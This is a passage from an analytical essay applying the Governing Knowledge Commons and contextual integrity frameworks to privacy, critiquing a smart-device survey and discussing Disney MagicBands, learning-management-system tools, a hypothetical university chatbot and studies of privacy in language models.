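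In the second part, each respondent rated three information flows built from random combinations of parameters, such as an Amazon Echo sending recorded audio to its manufacturer. For each flow, they then said whether adding a condition, an aim or a consequence would make it more or less appropriate.

Conditions such as consent or notification raised the ratings. Advertising as a purpose lowered them, while academic research and developing new features made little difference on average. Respondents also gave lower ratings when the recipient was an unnamed "third party" than when it was the manufacturer or when no recipient was mentioned.

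Ratings were higher when descriptions left out the purpose. The authors suggest that people who see no recipient imagine one that suits them, and the same may happen with a missing purpose. This supports Nissenbaum's insistence on complete descriptions, but it also complicates the authors' advice that manufacturers state every parameter, including the purpose. A company that discloses an advertising purpose may get a worse reaction than one that states no purpose, so companies have a reason to stay vague unless they are required to be specific.

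### Problems with the survey's results

The survey reveals little about rules in Ostrom's sense, because its "consequences" were not sanctions. Respondents considered whether the device needed the information to function properly, or whether someone would use the information to personalise content or produce summary statistics. The last two are purposes and could just as well have appeared under "aim". The first is closer to a sanction, since it implies that a user who refuses may lose something. The extra charge in the television scenario is a clearer penalty, but the researchers did not include it in the ratings.

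Their account of anonymity is inconsistent. They report that stating a condition, including anonymity, made flows seem more appropriate, but later write that anonymity does not meaningfully affect acceptability or behaviour. Perhaps anonymity improves people's opinion of a flow without changing what they would do about it. Even then, the statement about acceptability would be wrong, and the 55 percent figure leaves a large minority whose behaviour might change.

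The comparison of subgroups has more serious problems. The authors divided respondents by whether the socks scenario worried them, then split each group by how many devices they owned and, separately, by whether third-party sharing concerned them. These are the average ratings, with the number of people in brackets. Zero is neutral.

| Worried by the socks scenario? | More than two devices | Two or fewer devices | Concerned about third parties | Not concerned about third parties |
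|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.53 (48) | 0.5 (35) | 0.5 (52) | 0.6 (31) |
| Yes | 0.06 (94) | 0.05 (92) | 0.05 (171) | 0.7 (15) |

Both ways of splitting the respondents give 83 unworried and 186 worried. That adds up to 269 people, not 284, and the authors do not explain why the other 15 are missing.

The authors describe three groups, with positive, neutral and negative perceptions. The positive group is clearly different from the other two. But the neutral group averages 0.06, and the negative group, called "slightly dissatisfied", averages 0.05, which is still above zero. A difference of 0.01 is no basis for treating these two groups as separate communities. The authors quote angrier comments from the negative group, but they say that individual comments are not representative.

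The 0.7 in the bottom row also looks wrong. The same 186 people average about 0.055 when grouped by device and about 0.10 when grouped by their views on third parties. These averages should nearly match if everyone rated a similar number of flows, and they would if 0.7 were a misprint for 0.07. In that case, the authors would also be wrong to say that these 15 people see information flows much as unworried respondents do.

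The survey therefore offers little support for a detailed breakdown of device owners into communities. None of this affects the simpler finding that people worried by the socks scenario rated flows lower than those who were not.

### Where expectations come from

The activists' norms came from both inside and outside their groups. Organisers mostly worked out what was acceptable as they went along, but their choices reflected outside threats. In one case, a hostile outsider pointed out that absences from a planned student walkout would give the authorities a list of undocumented pupils. Fearing deportations, the group redesigned the protest so that friends and supporters would take part too, which made it harder to tell who was undocumented.

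The survey shows less directly where norms come from. The authors suggest that people judge a smart television partly by the norms they had for ordinary televisions, whereas a voice assistant has no obvious predecessor. They also asked where respondents learned about privacy on their devices. Online forums were the most common source, at just over 30 percent, followed by privacy policies at 28 percent and friends and family at 25 percent. Only 9 percent named technical experts and 3 percent legal experts.

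The authors conclude that no majority of respondents looked to any single source, but elsewhere they say that 159 respondents looked to privacy policies, which would be 56 percent. Since the five percentages add up to about 95, they may be shares of all answers rather than shares of people. If so, most respondents did look to the companies' privacy policies, and manufacturers have more influence over expectations than the authors' conclusion suggests.

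Researchers can learn where people get information without observing how a norm forms. Everyone read about the same neighbour and the same engineer, so there was no comparison group to show whether either changed anyone's mind. To find out, researchers would have to vary what people hear or follow the same owners over time.

The survey also cannot show what people would do in practice. Respondents could say they would spend an hour on their television settings without having to do it. Their answers also depended on how the question was worded. More people said they would seek a work-around than said they would change their behaviour, though a work-around is a change in behaviour. The New York organisers' decision to destroy their mailing list is better evidence of commitment, because they gave up an easy way to reach supporters.

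Even an accurate record of preferences would not establish whether an information flow is appropriate. One respondent complained that privacy policies were hard to read and that companies shared a lot, but added that anyone who wanted the services had to live with it. Such resignation can look the same as approval in a table of averages.

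## Applying the combined approach to data-driven and AI systems

An organisation that runs a data-driven system needs more than user ratings to judge whether its information flows are appropriate. Under GKC-CI, it has four further things to do:

1. Identify the communities that the system affects, including people whom the data describe but who never use it.
2. Describe each information flow in full, with all eight parameters of the combined framework.
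3. Compare the written rules with what actually happens.
4. Find out who made the rules, who had no say, and whether the people affected regard the process as legitimate.

Analysts still have to answer Nissenbaum's question of whether an information flow serves the purposes of its context, and these steps give them facts to work with.

### An illustration: a university chatbot

In a hypothetical example, a university gives its students a chatbot that answers questions about courses, fees and welfare. The vendor keeps the messages and uses them to train its language models.

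Students are the obvious community, but they also write about flatmates, parents and tutors who may never have opened the chatbot. Welfare staff have an interest too, since a student who distrusts the chatbot may stop asking for help. The flow to the vendor looks like this:

| Parameter | University chatbot |
|---|---|
| Sender | The university, through the chatbot |
| Recipient | The vendor |
| Subject | The student, and anyone the student mentions |
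| Information type | Messages, including details of health and money |
| Aim | To train the vendor's language models |
| Condition | When the student has not opted out |
| Modality | "May" |
| Consequence | A student who opts out loses the saved chat history |

A student who asks for help with the rent probably expects the message to go to the university so that someone can answer it. Using the message to train a model is a different flow, with a different recipient and aim. If the model later repeats part of the message to another customer, that is a third flow and needs its own description.

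Suppose the contract requires the vendor to remove names before training, but students paste in whole emails and the vendor's filter misses nicknames and room numbers. Students can opt out, but the setting is three menus down and almost nobody finds it. As a result, students get less protection than someone reading the written rules would expect.

The purchasing office and the vendor's lawyers agreed these terms without involving any students. Training a commercial product does little for education, so the flow looks weak on Nissenbaum's test as well. The university could forbid training on messages, or let the students' union vote on it. A vote would still leave out the flatmates, so the university would need a separate rule to protect people whom students mention.

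### Disney World as a smart city

Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider studied Walt Disney World in Florida, which resembles a city run by one company. Visitors wear MagicBands, wristbands with radio chips that open hotel rooms, pay for meals and reveal the wearer's location. The study won the award for best full research paper at iConference 2021, an information science conference. It began after Sanfilippo noticed facial and voice recognition at the resort on a family trip, according to *Sanfilippo paper named a finalist for iConference's Lee Dirks Award* (University of Illinois School of Information Sciences, 2021).

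*Technofuturism in Play* (2023), a book chapter on the same research, combines GKC and CI. The researchers recorded the kinds of sensors in the parks and labelled the CI parameters in Disney's privacy policy and its answers to common questions. They also used software to score how positive or negative the language was in 12,506 blog posts about five action arenas: seamless experiences, safety, personalisation, guest tracking and optimisation, which includes shortening queues. The posts came from 112 blogs, which they divided into Disney's own, those Disney endorses and those of other visitors.

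All three groups liked personalisation. They disagreed most about tracking, with visitors calling it excessive and opaque and Disney describing it in slightly positive terms. Visitors were slightly positive about safety, and Disney was much more positive. One story shows why visitors might accept surveillance for safety. An employee scanned a lost five-year-old's MagicBand, and the girl was back with her parents within minutes.

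Bloggers wrote more favourably about many tracking technologies when they did not use the word "tracking", so the scores partly measure reactions to the word. A negative score also does not identify which flow is inappropriate, because a blogger who complains about tracking may not say who receives the data or on what terms.

Comparing the written rules with practice is more informative. Visitors may show photo identification instead of having a fingerprint scanned, but many employees did not know about this option and few visitors seemed to use it. Disney tells guests that it discards the fingerprint image, but it keeps a number derived from the fingerprint for up to 30 days after the ticket expires. The police could seek that number through a court order.

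*Technofuturism in Play* advises cities to copy Disney's willingness to survey its guests and revise its practices, but warns them against copying its surveillance. Disney's guests chose to come, tend to trust the company and go home after a few days, whereas residents cannot easily leave a city. The evidence that Disney responds to its guests is mixed. In one place the chapter says that Disney withdrew a shopping app because visitors found it creepy, but in another it attributes a similar explanation to bloggers' speculation. Guests who fill in a survey still do not make the rules, so the resort is close to the imposed pattern in the earlier case studies, and a city that copied only the surveys would be too.

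### Third-party tools in learning management systems

A learning management system is the website where students find course materials and submit work. Universities connect it to other companies' tools, such as plagiarism checkers and software that watches students during exams, and these tools can collect student data. In *Privacy Governance Not Included*, Sanfilippo, Apthorpe and colleagues (2023) asked who decides which tools to allow. They sent a questionnaire to IT staff at seven universities, analysed online documents from 112 universities, and interviewed 25 people who help govern data at 14 universities. They based their interview questions and analysis on GKC and did not describe flows by CI's five parameters, so the study applies GKC alone.

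Universities offered an average of 54 add-on tools, and at some universities instructors could add a tool to their own course without the usual review. One interviewee said that the finance office ignored free tools and that the lawyers stopped checking once they saw a licence for educational use. A free version of the chatbot in the illustration could pass both checks. Interviewees reported a formal policy 12 times and an impact assessment only twice. Of the 25 interviewees, 18 said that other decision-makers did not share their concerns.

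The University of Michigan did better. Its departments assessed each tool with a common form, and the university shared the completed forms so that others could see which tools had already passed. Some better-funded universities also ran workshops on how to keep student data on a university's own servers, and 23 universities sent people to one of them. The authors see here the beginnings of a knowledge commons in which the shared resource is expertise about governance.

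They also report that poorer institutions, such as community colleges, depend more on free tools that send data elsewhere. This is plausible, but their accepted manuscript includes no figures on the link with wealth, and in an editing note left in the text, someone asks whether they have data to support it.

The larger gap is that they interviewed no students. Twenty-four of the 25 interviewees were staff or administrators and the other was a faculty member. All had volunteered after a workshop on data governance, so they probably cared about the subject more than most of their colleagues. The study is good evidence that students have little say over these tools, but it cannot show which information flows students would accept if they did have a say.

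### Bringing governance into technical design

Engineers decide what a tool collects before a committee reviews it. *Designing for the Privacy Commons* (2021), a computer scientist's chapter in *Governing Privacy in Knowledge Commons*, discusses how communities could take part earlier. It cites Wong and Mulligan's review of 64 papers on design and privacy. In 56 percent of the papers, researchers used design to solve an already defined privacy problem. Only 11 percent used design to criticise existing approaches or imagine alternatives, for example by asking whose privacy was at stake.

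One of the chapter's six proposals is participatory design, in which the people who will live with a technology help create it. The method developed in Scandinavia in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and unions there used it to give workers influence over workplace technology. The chapter reports almost no attempts to apply it to privacy. It describes a possible model in Community PlanIt, an online game that residents of Boston and Detroit used in local planning. Players had to answer a question before they could read other people's answers. The game was deliberately inefficient, and some players said it made them reconsider their views.

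Some programs check each information flow against a list of norms. Earlier versions took their norms from fixed sources such as laws. The chapter also suggests building programs that can take them from a community's continuing discussions, so that the software changes when the community's views change.

The chapter also considers differential privacy, a method of adding random noise to results computed from many people's data. In its basic form, the probability of any result can differ by a factor of at most *e*^ε between two datasets that differ by one person's record. The number ε sets the strength of the guarantee. When ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.11, so an outsider learns very little about whether any one person's record was included.

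The chatbot vendor could train its models with differential privacy, which would limit what they reveal about a single student. A flatmate mentioned by several students would get weaker protection, because the guarantee covers one record at a time. Differential privacy also cannot be used to determine whether students' messages should train a commercial product at all. The chapter proposes that the community decide which results to release and for what purpose, then use differential privacy to carry out that decision. These are proposals for research, and the chapter reports no system built on them.

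### Sanfilippo's work on AI

Sanfilippo has also co-written several pieces on AI, but it would be a mistake to treat them all as applications of GKC-CI. The University of Illinois' *Publications* page for her research group lists three of them:

- a 2023 comment to a US government agency on AI accountability, with Kilhoffer, Nikolich and Zhou;
- a 2025 comparison of AI regulations around the world, with Silva, Kilhoffer and Oh;
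- a 2025 study of public reactions to Sora, OpenAI's text-to-video model, with Zhou, Choudhry and Gumusel.

None of the titles mentions GKC or CI, and the list gives no reason to credit either framework with the results.

In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) studied OpenAI's public language from December 2015 to July 2025. Of 424 articles on the company's website, only 16 contained "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those contained just one instance. In 2024 the articles used "safe" or "safety" 687 times and "ethics" seven times. The article that used "ethics" most announced a new executive whose previous job title at Uber included the word.

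The study uses word counts, topic modelling and close reading, and draws on neither GKC nor CI. Word counts are a rough guide, since an article can discuss fairness without using the word "ethics". "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, perhaps because it is also a technical term for how a trained system chooses its actions. The study examines what OpenAI published, but a GKC study would also have to examine how the company makes decisions and who takes part.

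*Governing the Digital Commons*, by Sanfilippo, Frischmann and colleagues, uses GKC but not CI. The two-page text introduces a set of papers at a 2026 conference and has no findings of its own. One of those papers, by Kaushik and Sanfilippo, examines AI-generated content on social media and describes loopholes that allow scams and deepfakes to deceive users.

### Contextual integrity in language models

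Computer scientists have meanwhile used CI, without GKC, to study how language models handle personal information. Shvartzshnaider, who helped to develop GKC-CI, and Vasisht Duddu reviewed nine such studies in *Position* and concluded that all of them applied the theory inadequately. They set four requirements:

| Requirement | Studies that met it |
|---|---|
| Treat privacy as appropriate flow | 1 of 9 |
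| Judge flows by the norms of a social context | 0 of 9 |
| State all five parameters | 7 of 9 |
| Assess whether the norms are legitimate | 0 of 9 |

Most of the studies therefore used CI's vocabulary without its method for judging whether an information flow is appropriate. They used laws, survey answers or general instructions, such as sharing only what a task requires, in place of norms. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object that photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate that person's privacy. Preferences can also be a poor guide, since patients may dislike disease reporting even though it serves public health.

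The verdict is a little harsh on studies that deliberately left legitimacy out of their scope. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept that such work can still be useful as a test of legal compliance or user preferences, provided it is not presented as a full test of CI. A more practical complaint is that none of the nine studies checked whether a model's answers changed when researchers reworded a question or reordered the options. If they do, a score may reflect the wording more than the model's grasp of privacy.

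Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* that attempts to put CI into practice "tend to encode fixed privacy norms". They mean norms that developers take from laws, surveys or their own judgement, and that cannot easily adapt as expectations change. They rely on Shvartzshnaider and Duddu for much of this argument, so it is not independent confirmation. Their own evidence concerns the broader problem of privacy methods designed with no particular application in mind. They read 31 papers on protecting what people type into language models, and more than three-quarters proposed a method for general use. All 11 publicly available tools they found were also for general use.

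### Whether attention to governance would help

These methods lack a source of norms that people can question and revise, since nobody is in a position to defend or amend a survey average. Governance could supply such a source. In the illustration, a student council could decide what the vendor may do with messages, publish its reasons and review the decision every year.

It would also widen the list of people to consult. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu suggest that agreement on norms may require discussion among experts, such as researchers, government representatives and people from industry. Someone working through the GKC questions would ask why these examples don't include ordinary users.

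A general-purpose chatbot makes this difficult because its users are not a community in any useful sense. They may want help with homework, a medical worry or a letter to the landlord, and have no common institutions through which to agree on anything. Ganesh and colleagues recommend separate versions of language models for uses with very different privacy needs, such as health care. Separate versions would also help with governance, because it is easier to decide who should have a say over a health service or university chatbot than over a product for everyone.

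The provider also sets most of the rules. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that technical design can enforce rules on AI just as licences and norms can, for example by restricting what an interface allows or who may download a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Users can agree on a norm but may have no way to make the provider's software follow it. A university has more power than its students because it can refuse to sign a contract, but it may still be unable to check whether practice matches the rules. One interviewee in *Privacy Governance Not Included* had to judge the privacy of tools whose makers would not let anyone see the code.

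Case studies are also slow. An interviewee at Michigan said the university's system took years of planning and revision. A vendor may replace a language model several times in that period, so a careful study of a chatbot could be out of date by the time researchers finish it.

No published study seems to use GKC-CI to test how a language model or an AI agent handles personal information. The closest work, *Automating Governing Knowledge Commons and Contextual Integrity (GKC-CI) Privacy Policy Annotations*, uses language models to label the eight GKC-CI parameters in companies' privacy policies. The researchers trained 50 models on examples from 16 hand-labelled policies. The best, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, was 90.65 percent accurate, with a label counted as correct only if it matched the human's text exactly. They then used it on 456 policies, at an average cost of 23 to 44 cents each.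 Two research assistants had taken a semester to label the original 16.

This makes one slow part of the work much faster, but only for written rules. The models were doing the labelling, and nobody tested how they handled personal information themselves. Researchers could test this by giving an AI agent a norm the students had agreed on and a conflicting vendor default, and seeing which it followed. They could then have the students change the norm and check whether the agent's behaviour changed too.
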